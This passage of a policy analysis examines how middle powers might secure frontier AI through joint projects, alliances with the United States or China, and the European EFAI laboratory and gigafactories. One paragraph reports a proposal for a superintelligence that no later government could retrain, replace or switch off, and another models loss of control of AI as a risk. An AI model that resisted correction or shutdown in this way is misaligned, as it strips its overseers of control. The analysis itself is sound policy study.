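The rule can be expensive. Suppose that states A, B and C share the cost of a €30 billion project equally. If each task went to the best company, A would get €17 billion of work, while B and C would get €6.5 billion each, much less than the €10 billion they each pay. To even things out, the partners move tasks worth €6 billion from A to B and C, where less experienced companies charge 50% more for them. Those tasks now cost €9 billion, so the whole project costs €33 billion, and each state pays €11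 billion and gets €11 billion of work.

Fair return has raised the total by 10%, but A still pays €11 billion instead of the €30 billion it would have spent alone. Financially, the rule is a good bargain if it keeps B and C in the project. The example leaves out the time lost while companies learn unfamiliar tasks and the partners renegotiate whenever the design changes.

The French Senate's *Improve Industrial Cooperation*, a report from the early years of FCAS, criticises fair return for raising costs and duplicating skills. It quotes France's Court of Auditors, which found that countries sometimes bid for work in areas where their skills are weak because they want to improve them. Spain's arrival also made the first phase of FCAS larger and more expensive, because the partners had to find work for Spanish companies. The report blames the delays and overruns of the A400M, a military transport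 plane, largely on overly complex governance. It recommends the "best athlete" principle, under which the company with proven ability leads each part. Dassault used the same principle to argue for more control, so a sensible rule for choosing contractors can also look like an attempt by the strongest partner to take over.

An AI coalition would have less work to divide among its members than an aircraft project, because much of its budget would go to Nvidia or another foreign supplier for chips, no matter which member hosted them. Members would probably still compete for the data centre, the research jobs and the first access to the model. If they settled the dispute by giving each country a small data centre, it would be harder to train one large model.

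### How close these cases are to AI

The features of joint projects that matter most for AI are how quickly the target changes, whether one site can do the core work, and whether governments are guaranteed customers.

| Project | How fast the target moves | Can one site do the core work? | Guaranteed government customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Slowly; designs sell for decades | Only final assembly | No, though state-owned Air France was the first to fly the A300 |
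| Galileo | Slowly; satellites last for over ten years | No | Yes, the EU pays for the system |
| CERN | Slowly; a big accelerator takes over ten years | Yes | It has no product, but members fund it |
| Joint fighters | Slowly; a generation lasts for decades | Only final assembly | Yes, the members' air forces |
| Frontier AI | Within months | Largely, or a few linked sites | Not yet; ministries can buy American models |

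CERN is the best model for organising the work, because an AI project would also benefit from having its equipment and researchers in one place. But Airbus is the closest parallel overall. It had to win customers from established American companies, develop expensive products before it could sell any, and buy a crucial component from the United States. The governments behind it kept funding it through years of poor sales.

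The comparison between Airbus and an AI coalition fails mainly because AI models become outdated faster than aircraft. Airbus took four years to deliver its first aircraft, and airlines still wanted the A300 after three more years of weak sales. An AI coalition couldn't wait that long for customers, because its first model would be outdated by then. It would also depend more on American permission than Airbus did, because it would need new chips for every generation of models.

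## Joining a leading power

A smaller state can join the United States or China instead of building its own AI with partners. It can offer money, land and electricity for data centres, factories that make chips or their parts, or political support against the other leading power. In return, it usually wants chips, access to the best models or military protection. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. If so, the United States also has reasons to want partners.

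### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, seven countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. India, Qatar, the UAE, Germany and the EU had joined by then, but Canada had not.

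The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of intentions with no budget, deadlines or penalties. Its most valuable line for a smaller state is "we will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", which covers the full range of AI technology. Members promise only to try, so one that refuses access doesn't break the agreement.

When India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, declared that "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). This statement guaranteed little. In June, the Commerce Department cut off all foreigners, including those in Pax Silica countries, from Anthropic's newest models. The ban was still in force on 25 June, when the European Commission signed the declaration for the EU (European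 Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). A State Department representative defended the ban by saying that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

Members have received little money so far. In March, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, and in August it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of the fund the government had spent, and by 17 November could not confirm that anyone had won the Panama contract. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, is sympathetic to the alliance but sees "few tangible outcomes to date". Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines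 have protested against one of the larger plans, an industrial hub there the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026).

The separate American AI Exports Program is meant to sell complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) found that the programme was still in its opening phase a year after its announcement. The Commerce Department had asked groups of companies for proposals between April and June.

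### The San Francisco declaration

In November 2026, the United States tried to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The worry about regulation had some basis. The EU has one of the world's strictest AI laws, and in June 35 countries had signed a separate Pax Silica statement on AI that favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

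Ten countries signed the new declaration in San Francisco on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. No EU country signed. The meeting was a "Founders Retreat", so some members may not have been invited, but the American government had either lost or left out the countries that make Europe's lithography machines.

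Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. The technology includes software, materials and know-how whose theft could give an enemy a military advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks. The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on the adoption of "SI", or super intelligence, in key industries. Super intelligence doesn't exist yet, so the signatories seem to use the term for advanced AI in general.

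The San Francisco text is more detailed than the first declaration on what members should guard, but it does not set up a shared stock of chips or give members a right to use American models. Pax Silica therefore fails the first two tests for seeking allies to keep pace, and it fails the third because its stated aim is secure supply chains.

### The Gulf route

The United Arab Emirates negotiated its own deal with Washington. In May 2025, the two governments announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, equal to about a sixth of the worldwide AI data centre capacity counted by Stanford HAI. One gigawatt of it is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

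In exchange, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from reaching third countries. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the company had already begun to remove Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, each licence covered roughly half a percent of Stanford HAI's world total for AI computing power.

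Chatham House considers the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and location to win real concessions. But few other states have as much to offer. American rules limit which customers Gulf data centres may serve, and the centres need many customers to be profitable. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) suggests European AI companies as customers, because they can rent large numbers of chips without raising the same American fears as Chinese companies.

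Iran attacked some data centres in the Gulf during its war with the United States and Israel. In September 2026 the UAE was reconsidering the design of its data-centre campus and might spread the buildings out and protect them better, though G42 said that construction was going to plan. The threat to these sites is a physical form of what alliance theorists call entrapment, which means being drawn into an ally's conflict.

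Gulf governments are also investing in AI abroad. On 10 September, the UAE announced a €40 billion package for Germany, including about 1 gigawatt of data centres. In June, the Emirati fund MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral announced plans to expand a French project to as much as 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. These investments are still mostly plans. AGSI sees them as a way to earn money outside the region while attacks hold back returns at home.

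### Agreements with companies

A government can also deal directly with an AI company. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers help with local data centres and a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country. Partner governments are expected to invest in OpenAI's wider data centre programme, and the UAE was the first to join. That July, the British government signed a legally non-binding memorandum with OpenAI on infrastructure, public services and security research.

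Companies and their home government can want different things. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, the policy writer Anton Leicht proposes that other democracies offer better conditions to American developers in conflict with their own government. This would give the developers somewhere to go and the host countries some influence over the United States. But a company whose staff, chips and headquarters are mostly in the United States can't easily leave, and until it does, Washington can overrule its promises, as it did in June.

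Lawfare points out that the Trump administration has already tied access to American AI to unrelated trade demands. A state that has signed a contract with an American company may therefore have to meet Washington's trade demands as well as pay the company.

### China's offer

China's most attractive offer is its AI models, which smaller states can use without signing an agreement. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 performed within a few percent of the best American ones at a tenth of the price, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Many Chinese models are also open-weight.

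Even states on good terms with Washington have built on Chinese models. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi also built their K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen that year, the same year the UAE announced its AI campus with the United States. Neither country had to choose a side to use Qwen, because it only had to download the model.

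Chinese hardware is harder to sell abroad. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement a day later. American officials had just warned companies worldwide that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. China also had few chips to export. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for use in China.

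China has also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, which competes with Pax Silica for members, but a state can use Chinese models without joining the organization. Chinese developers could stop publishing those models, however, and Lawfare notes that neither leading power has shown much restraint in exploiting other countries' dependence. China has repeatedly restricted exports of critical minerals for political ends.

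### The Vassal's Wager

Allying with a leading power is a much bigger gamble if the race ends in superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues modelled this case in 2025. Once AI does most AI research, they argue, the leader's advantage keeps growing until one of three things happens: it gains a decisive strategic advantage, it loses control of its AI, or a rival that is falling behind starts a war to stop it. They call the strategy of joining one side and hoping that it wins the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to pay off, four things have to go right:

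1. The leading powers avoid a major war.
2. The smaller state's patron develops superintelligence first.
3. The patron keeps control of it.
4. The patron then respects its ally, which could no longer resist if it didn't.

Suppose the first has an 85% chance of holding, and the other three have chances of 60%, 80% and 70%, each given that the earlier ones hold. Although each of these invented numbers is above 50%, the chance that all four hold is 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 29%.

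Staying out would not protect a smaller state from a world war or an uncontrolled superintelligence, so a 29% chance of success is not in itself a reason to stay neutral. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% in this example, if the rival would be equally good at keeping control. Joining instead affects how the winner treats the smaller state. Suppose the winner would respect its own ally 70% of the time, a neutral state 25% of the time and its rival's ally 10% of the time.

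| Choice | Chance that the winner respects the state | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Join the patron | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46% | 0.68 × 46% = 31% |
| Stay neutral | 25% | 0.68 × 25% = 17% |

With these numbers, a state should join even though it will probably be disappointed. If the winner respected neutral states 46% of the time, joining would bring no advantage. The decision depends on whether a country with overwhelming power would still reward old allies, a situation that has no close historical precedent.

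Joining can also harm other states. If the extra competition lowered the chance of keeping control from 80% to 70%, the new ally would still have a 27% chance of a good outcome, but a neutral state's chance would fall from 17% to 15%. Every smaller state could have a reason to join a side even if they would all be safer staying neutral.

The bet matters much less if AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own development. Amadori and colleagues find this scenario harder to predict. In it, smaller states would keep some bargaining power and could judge an alliance by what it delivered each year.

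### Leicht against Caffarra

In October 2026, Leicht argued in the essay "Alliance Engine" that Europe should tie its industry to American AI laboratories. Leicht had made a similar case in *Forging a Pax Silica*, which argues that allies should do what they are already good at. It would be easier to persuade Germany to make industrial components with American AI than to build its own models.

According to Caffarra's account of the new essay, American companies have the models but struggle to build enough data centres at home. Europe has no frontier models, but it has factories, industrial data and engineers who know how to use them. Leicht wants governments to encourage joint ventures, subsidise them and relax their rules on industrial data. Once European factories and American models depended on each other, neither side could easily take advantage of the other. In an interview published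 by 80,000 Hours, Leicht stressed that the right policies would differ from country to country.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, replied the same month in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* and restated the argument in November. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, expects a model embedded in a company to take in the company's trade secrets, prices and customer contracts, and doubts that the data would stay in Europe. The main objection is that the profits would go to whoever has more bargaining power. That depends on each side's alternatives, and a factory rebuilt around one model no longer has a good alternative.

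Suppose a German machine maker and a Californian AI laboratory can earn €100 million a year together. Without the deal, the machine maker could earn €60 million with another model and the laboratory €10 million from other customers. If they split the extra €30 million equally, the machine maker gets €75 million and the laboratory €25 million. A few years later, the machine maker depends so heavily on the laboratory's model that switching would leave it with only €20 million. Staying together is now worth an extra €70 million, so an equal split gives the machine maker €55 million and the laboratory €45 million. The partnership still earns €100 million a year, but €20 million of that has shifted from the machine maker to the laboratory.

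Leicht would reply that the laboratory becomes dependent too. If it had invested so much in this one factory that leaving would cost it €30 million a year, the split would return to 75 and 25. But a laboratory with thousands of industrial customers loses little when one of them leaves. Caffarra compares this to app stores, where two companies deal with the developers of 2 million apps. European governments could strengthen manufacturers' position by bargaining for many of them together.

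Caffarra exaggerates in claiming that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable, since companies regularly enforce them in court. A contract offers weaker protection against an American export order. Caffarra would prefer Europe to build its own computing infrastructure, and open-weight models make it easier to do without American models. But open-weight models would also make Leicht's plan less dangerous, because a manufacturer that kept a tested one ready could threaten to leave its American partner and would have less to fear from it.

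### Making a patron's promises binding

Putting the terms of access in writing, as Chatham House advises, helps most against misunderstandings and small disputes. It does less to stop a government that has decided to break its word, so Forethought looks for ways to deter that. It suggests that smaller states host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and prepare to side with China. If the United States withheld its models, they could sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that governments are far from considering this now. It would also mean that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were strengthening the country they fear most.

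A second proposal is to give allies kill switches for American data centres. The allies would keep supplying chips and the United States would keep giving them access to its AI. If the United States cut off that access, the allies could destroy the data centres. This threat would still work after the United States no longer needed their chips. The arrangement would also give several foreign governments, and anyone who hacked them, the power to cripple the American economy. Washington seems unlikely to agree unless its allies had already threatened to withhold something essential.

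Forethought's most ambitious idea is to build a superintelligence that refuses to attack allies or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, so in the optimistic case it would give up little that it wanted. But this commitment would bind only if no later government could retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which means permanently handing military and political power to the AI. Allies would find this very hard to verify, because they would have to inspect how developers had trained the AI and judge who would win a struggle between it and the American government.

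Forethought therefore recommends starting with smaller demands, such as publishing the rules that govern AI models used by the American government and requiring military AI to obey international law. It expects smaller states to lose bargaining power as the United States pulls ahead, so it wants them to begin now.

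## Pooling resources among smaller states

Smaller states that don't want to depend on a patron can try to build advanced AI together, which lets them split the fixed cost of training.

Suppose that a frontier programme costs $10 billion a year and that serving each user costs another $50. A country with 10 million users would pay $1,050 per user on its own, $550 with one partner of the same size, and $193 with six. American companies can spread the fixed cost over even more people, and one with 500 million customers would need only $70 from each. A coalition therefore needs to attract users as well as member states, but the citizens of those states may prefer ChatGPT.

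### The 2025 blueprint

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues set out a plan for such a coalition. The lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and the 29 authors include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They compare four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI:

| Strategy | Does it reach the frontier? | Does it protect sovereignty? | Is it affordable? |
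|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Nearly, but several months late, and the supplier can restrict access | No | Cheap at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | No, they are more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Back national champions | No, efforts are scattered | Partly, though they may need foreign investors | No, each country pays for the same things |
| Form a multinational partnership | Achievable | Yes, through shared control | Yes, members split the cost |

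The comparison is too favorable to the partnership. Governments already use the other three strategies, so their faults are well known, while the partnership is only a proposal. Abecassis and colleagues took the table from an earlier paper, *An Airbus for AI*, and added the partnership to it. The partnership's row leaves out free-riding and disputes over who gets the work, which have troubled earlier joint projects.

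The plan for compute relies on machines that European governments had built or promised. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, was already running with 24,000 *GPUs*, the type of chip used for most AI work. A French machine, Alice Recoque, was due in 2026, and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each were due by 2027. The partners could start by renting compute, but Abecassis and colleagues want them to depend as little as possible on foreign owners.

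On talent, they point to Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but seems to have struggled because it lacked leading researchers. They think a coalition could attract such researchers with high salaries and a commitment to responsible development. They counted leading researchers with ties outside the United States and China using Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning". On data, they suggest sharing the cost of expert labelling and persuading companies to license their data to the project.

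The coalition would have fewer main sites than members, because researchers work better in large groups. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive proportional rights to the models. An appointed leadership would make most decisions without waiting for every government to agree. Abecassis and colleagues also think outsiders could rely on the coalition more than on a single state, because several owners with different interests would find it hard to agree on cutting anyone off.

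They reject the cheaper option of staying slightly behind the leaders and copying them. The leaders earn money from each advance and can spend it on the next, while a follower has to keep subsidising its own efforts. The follower's whole economy also has to use slightly worse tools.

### What it would cost to keep up

The blueprint's cost projections start from two models by xAI. Training Grok 4 cost about $480 million in 2025, including hardware and electricity but not staff. Abecassis and colleagues multiply this by 2.4 each year, in line with the trend from 2016 to 2024. The hardware for the cluster behind Grok 3 cost about $3 billion, which they multiply by 1.9 each year.

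| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures are for a single training run or cluster, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. The figures may also be much too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 to $10 billion by 2026, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. Abecassis and colleagues also repeat Epoch AI's warning to treat the numbers with caution.

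Even so, a group of rich countries could afford the projected $20.6 billion cluster. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, which launched a joint AI laboratory in December 2026, together produce roughly $14 trillion a year. The cluster would cost them about 0.15% of that, while Luxembourg alone would have to spend about a fifth of its annual output.

The rising cost is a harder problem. It grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, or almost sevenfold in three years (1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9 = 6.9). If seven countries split it equally, after three years each would pay about what it would have paid alone at the start, so pooling would have delayed that expense by about three years. If members paid in proportion to output, the large ones would gain less time. Germany produces more than a third of the seven countries' combined output, so its share would reach the original full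 price after about a year and a half.

The coalition would have to nearly double in size every year to keep each member's payments constant. Otherwise it would have to spend more, fall behind, or find a cheaper way to build AI. Abecassis and colleagues are partly counting on cheaper development. They accept that middle powers can't match American or Chinese spending in the short term, and want these countries to pay for many small experiments and a few large training runs. They argue that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

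### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, those seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's official announcement, describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities.

The laboratory is to start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, presumably as part of that sum. They include the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl supermarkets. Governments plan to add up to 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The laboratory is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according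 to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

According to the announcement, the companies have made a "seed commitment", but the countries are only "planning to support" the laboratory with computing time. The project also needs approval as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that EU countries use to run digital projects jointly. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval.

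EFAI therefore doesn't yet pass the first two tests for seeking allies to keep pace, which are a binding commitment and resources in common use. It could pass both in 2027. The evidence is mixed on the third test, whether governments aim to reach or track the frontier. President Macron told the Paris summit where EFAI began that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. But the laboratory's stated aims are to keep talented researchers in Europe and to produce the next generation of AI, which could mean never trying to match current models.

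### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 chips running without pause. The announcement doesn't specify the type of chip. If they were all H100s, the laboratory would compare with other holders of AI compute as follows:

| Compute | H100 equivalents | Multiple of the laboratory's share |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, planned | 11,400 | 1 |
| JUPITER, counting each chip as one H100 | 24,000 | 2 |
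| The chips one American licence let the UAE's G42 buy | 87,500 | 8 |
| Google, end of 2025 | about 5,000,000 | 440 |
| World, by Stanford HAI's count | 17,100,000 | 1,500 |

With newer Blackwell chips, the laboratory would have two and a half times as much, but by 2027 the others will have grown too.

The gap in money is even larger. The five American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $1.9 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the laboratory's €1 billion in roughly 14 hours. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the laboratory's disadvantage, since much of the American money goes on serving customers and some of it has nothing to do with AI. The laboratory also gets computing time on top of its cash. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that time would be worth $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years, roughly doubling the budget.

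Comparing training runs is fairer. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. EFAI could complete 35 such runs a year. Meta needed about 31 million GPU-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, also released in 2024, so EFAI could train three such models a year. These figures exclude the large amount of compute both companies used on earlier experiments.

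The current frontier is well out of the laboratory's reach. Grok 4 cost $480 million, which at $2 an hour would buy 240 million GPU-hours, more than two years of the laboratory's supply. The $2.8 billion run projected for 2027 would take about 14 years of that supply with H100s, or five to six years with Blackwells.

How the governments deliver the hours also matters, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place at the same time. If the laboratory had all of JUPITER to itself, it would use up its yearly hours in just under six months. A few hundred chips on each of several national machines could provide the same total hours, but the laboratory couldn't easily use them to train one big model. Abecassis and colleagues suggest linking data centres across borders to train models jointly, though they concede that concentrated compute still performs better.

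### A bet on new designs

EFAI's founders are looking beyond large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, the laboratory will study new designs such as models of the physical world. These learn to predict how objects and their surroundings will change, which would be useful for robots.

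This makes the shortage of chips less of a handicap. Researchers can test a new idea on a small scale and discard it if it fails. If the laboratory split its chip-hours among 20 projects, each would get 5 million a year, nearly twice what DeepSeek used for V3's final run. If each project had an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows why a small budget can achieve more through exploration than through one attempt to build a slightly worse version of an American model.

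But if a breakthrough design improved with more compute, as language models have, the laboratory would need a far larger cluster to exploit it. The laboratory plans to work openly, so Google could read about the discovery and try it on hundreds of times as many chips. European companies would benefit too, but they would have a short head start at best. That may satisfy the founders if their main goal is better AI for everyone. But a discovery that American companies exploit first is of limited use to a government that wants protection against another ban like the one in June.

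Openness also lets European countries outside the project free-ride on its research. The founders seem to accept this because openness makes the project more attractive to scientists.

### Shared supercomputers

European governments already pool a good deal of computing power for science by buying and running supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Canada joined on 30 October 2026, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to the JUPITER supercomputer.

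Canada's entry was part of a wider agreement with the EU, the Alliance for the Future. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) describes more than twenty measures on subjects from online trade to competition law. Canada is to become the EU's first "Associate Member", although the two sides have yet to define that status. They plan to let other like-minded countries take part in only some areas. Canada also hopes to join the EU's next research programme.

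Access to JUPITER is the clearest case of pooling in 2026, because the machine exists and Canadians can use it. But its 24,000 chips are shared among researchers in many fields and countries, so they can't keep Canada level with the frontier, and the Canadian government presented the access mainly as a benefit to science. Of the three tests, the access meets those for real commitment and real resources, but not the one for aiming to keep pace.

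In February 2026, EuroHPC and the Commission also opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which invites European developers to build general-purpose models equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. EuroHPC JU (2026) encourages them to use a "mixture of experts", a design that saves computing power by using only part of the model for each token. The challenge's minimum is lower than the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3, which has the same kind of design and had been available to download for over a year when the challenge opened. The number of parameters is a poor guide to quality, however.

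### The gigafactories

The EU's largest plan for shared AI compute has changed several times. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, Science|Business reported. Each would have around 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. By November, Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027. On 30 July 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven.

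Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, values the call at €30 billion but reports that only about €1 billion has been committed. Public funding could reach just under €10 billion, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*, which names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits among the bidders. Private investors would have to supply the rest. The EU could give up to four projects as much as €500 million each, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, and eighteen EU countries have signed an agreement to buy the computing capacity jointly.

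If these sites get built, one gigafactory with 100,000 chips could supply 876 million GPU-hours a year, almost nine times what EFAI expects. With Blackwell chips, it could complete the $2.8 billion training run projected for 2027 in under eight months. Several gigafactories could do it faster if they could link their machines well enough.

But nobody plans to reserve a gigafactory for a joint frontier model. The European Commission describes gigafactories as privately led and wants them to serve start-ups, researchers, industry and public bodies. Their owners will need paying customers, and a hospital could be one by renting a few chips to run a small model, without helping Europe build a frontier model. The 2027 date in the blueprint also looks unrealistic, because bidding opened only in July 2026.

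Two other EU schemes mainly fund the use of AI rather than the building of the best models. RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, began with a €107 million pilot in November 2025. *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) also reports €600 million for access to the gigafactories, none of which existed yet. In September 2026, 19 EU countries started a project for industrial AI that should bring in more than €10 billion, according to *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). An EU procedure lets each government subsidise its own companies' parts of the project, so the countries coordinate their spending without creating a common budget.

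### Company deals and national projects

Canada and Germany have an AI partnership, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, has made a deal with the German developer Aleph Alpha. Companies can combine their engineers and customers without waiting for dozens of ministries to agree on how to divide the work. But their shareholders decide what to build, and a struggling company may drop its frontier ambitions or sell itself to an American competitor, as DeepMind did in 2014. France is leading an AI centre for defence, and armed forces could be steady customers for European AI. Without them, a European general-purpose model would have to win its customers from American suppliers.

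At the Paris summit, eight large European companies promised to work together on AI projects. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, will develop computing capacity in Europe, while BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan centres for designing chips. Another 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035, but this figure is speculative because the projects have barely begun.

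The main Asian projects are national. In 2025, South Korea's government chose five domestic teams to compete in building Korean models. A model for Southeast Asian languages serves a whole region, but Singapore leads the project. Asian governments have less to build on than European ones, which already had EuroHPC, a common budget and decades of experience running joint projects.

A joint project may commit a government to little, as Germany's example shows. On 19 October, six weeks before it helped launch EFAI, Germany announced a deal with Nvidia to bring more Nvidia chips to the country, reportedly for hundreds of millions of euros. A government can sensibly do both, since EFAI won't produce anything for years. But Germany has limited money and attention, and a deal that delivers chips soon may seem more urgent than a laboratory whose results are uncertain.

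### Is building together worth it?

Some critics think smaller states should focus less on building AI and more on using it. Leicht and Ball, for example, argue that middle powers could lead at adapting frontier models to their own economies. Wider use of an older model can save more time than limited use of the best one. Suppose the best model saves each user five hours a week and a free older one saves four. In a country of 10 million workers, the best model would save 10 million hours a week if 20% used it, while the older one would save 12 million if 30% did.

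In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) likewise see specific applications as Europe's best chance to catch up. One of them, Holger Hoos, also helped write the blueprint, so supporting such applications doesn't rule out wanting a joint frontier model.

The example leaves out the risk of being cut off and assumes that being slightly behind does little harm. That is plausible for office work, but not for defending computer networks against attackers with better models.

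A more basic objection is that a coalition of smaller states can't be self-reliant. JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips, AMD is one of EFAI's founding partners, and Stan points out that the gigafactories will depend on American chips too. The blueprint assumes that members can keep buying them. If the United States extended its chip controls to Europe, a joint project would have to stop growing.

That would still be better than what happened in June, when customers lost Fable overnight. Chips already installed would keep working, and a coalition could keep using any model it had trained. It would fall behind in the race over months or years, which would leave time to negotiate. Abecassis and colleagues do not promise complete independence. They want the partners to focus on models first, because good AI might later help Europe design its own chips. The Commission hopes that large orders from the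 gigafactories will eventually support a European chip industry, but neither plan would help a coalition that lost access to American chips in 2027.

Brookings recommends a more modest aim, protecting freedom of choice, which would be cheaper to pursue together. Governments could share the cost of testing foreign models, or adapt open-weight models to their languages and laws. This work needs far fewer chips, so a partnership with EFAI's budget could do it well. Members would still have something useful if faster AI progress put the frontier out of reach.

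Abecassis and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect that a partnership that fell short of the frontier would still leave behind trained researchers, good data and better infrastructure. But they argue that only models competitive with the frontier would make members less vulnerable to dependence and weakness. Whether they are right depends largely on how close open-weight models stay to the frontier. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models or fell far behind, a modest partnership would have far fewer strong models to build on. A coalition that started building only then would have to pay several times more.

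## Using supply chains and joint demands to influence the leaders

Smaller states that can't keep pace with the leading powers can still try to influence them. At the G7 summit in June 2026, European leaders simply asked for access to American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as saying that Europe and America had "complementary strengths" and a "mutual interest" in sharing technology. A government that controls a chokepoint in the supply chain can back such a request with a threat.

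### Four steps in the chain

A chokepoint gives a government leverage if it can stop its companies from selling and if the buyer would suffer badly before finding another supplier. The time until a refusal to sell hurts the buyer can be very different from the time needed to replace the supplier, as these rough estimates show.

| Step | Main suppliers | When a refusal would hurt | Time to replace them |
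|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | After years, or months if ASML also stopped repairs | 5 to 15 years |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | Within weeks | 3 to 5 years for a first factory, longer for full volume |
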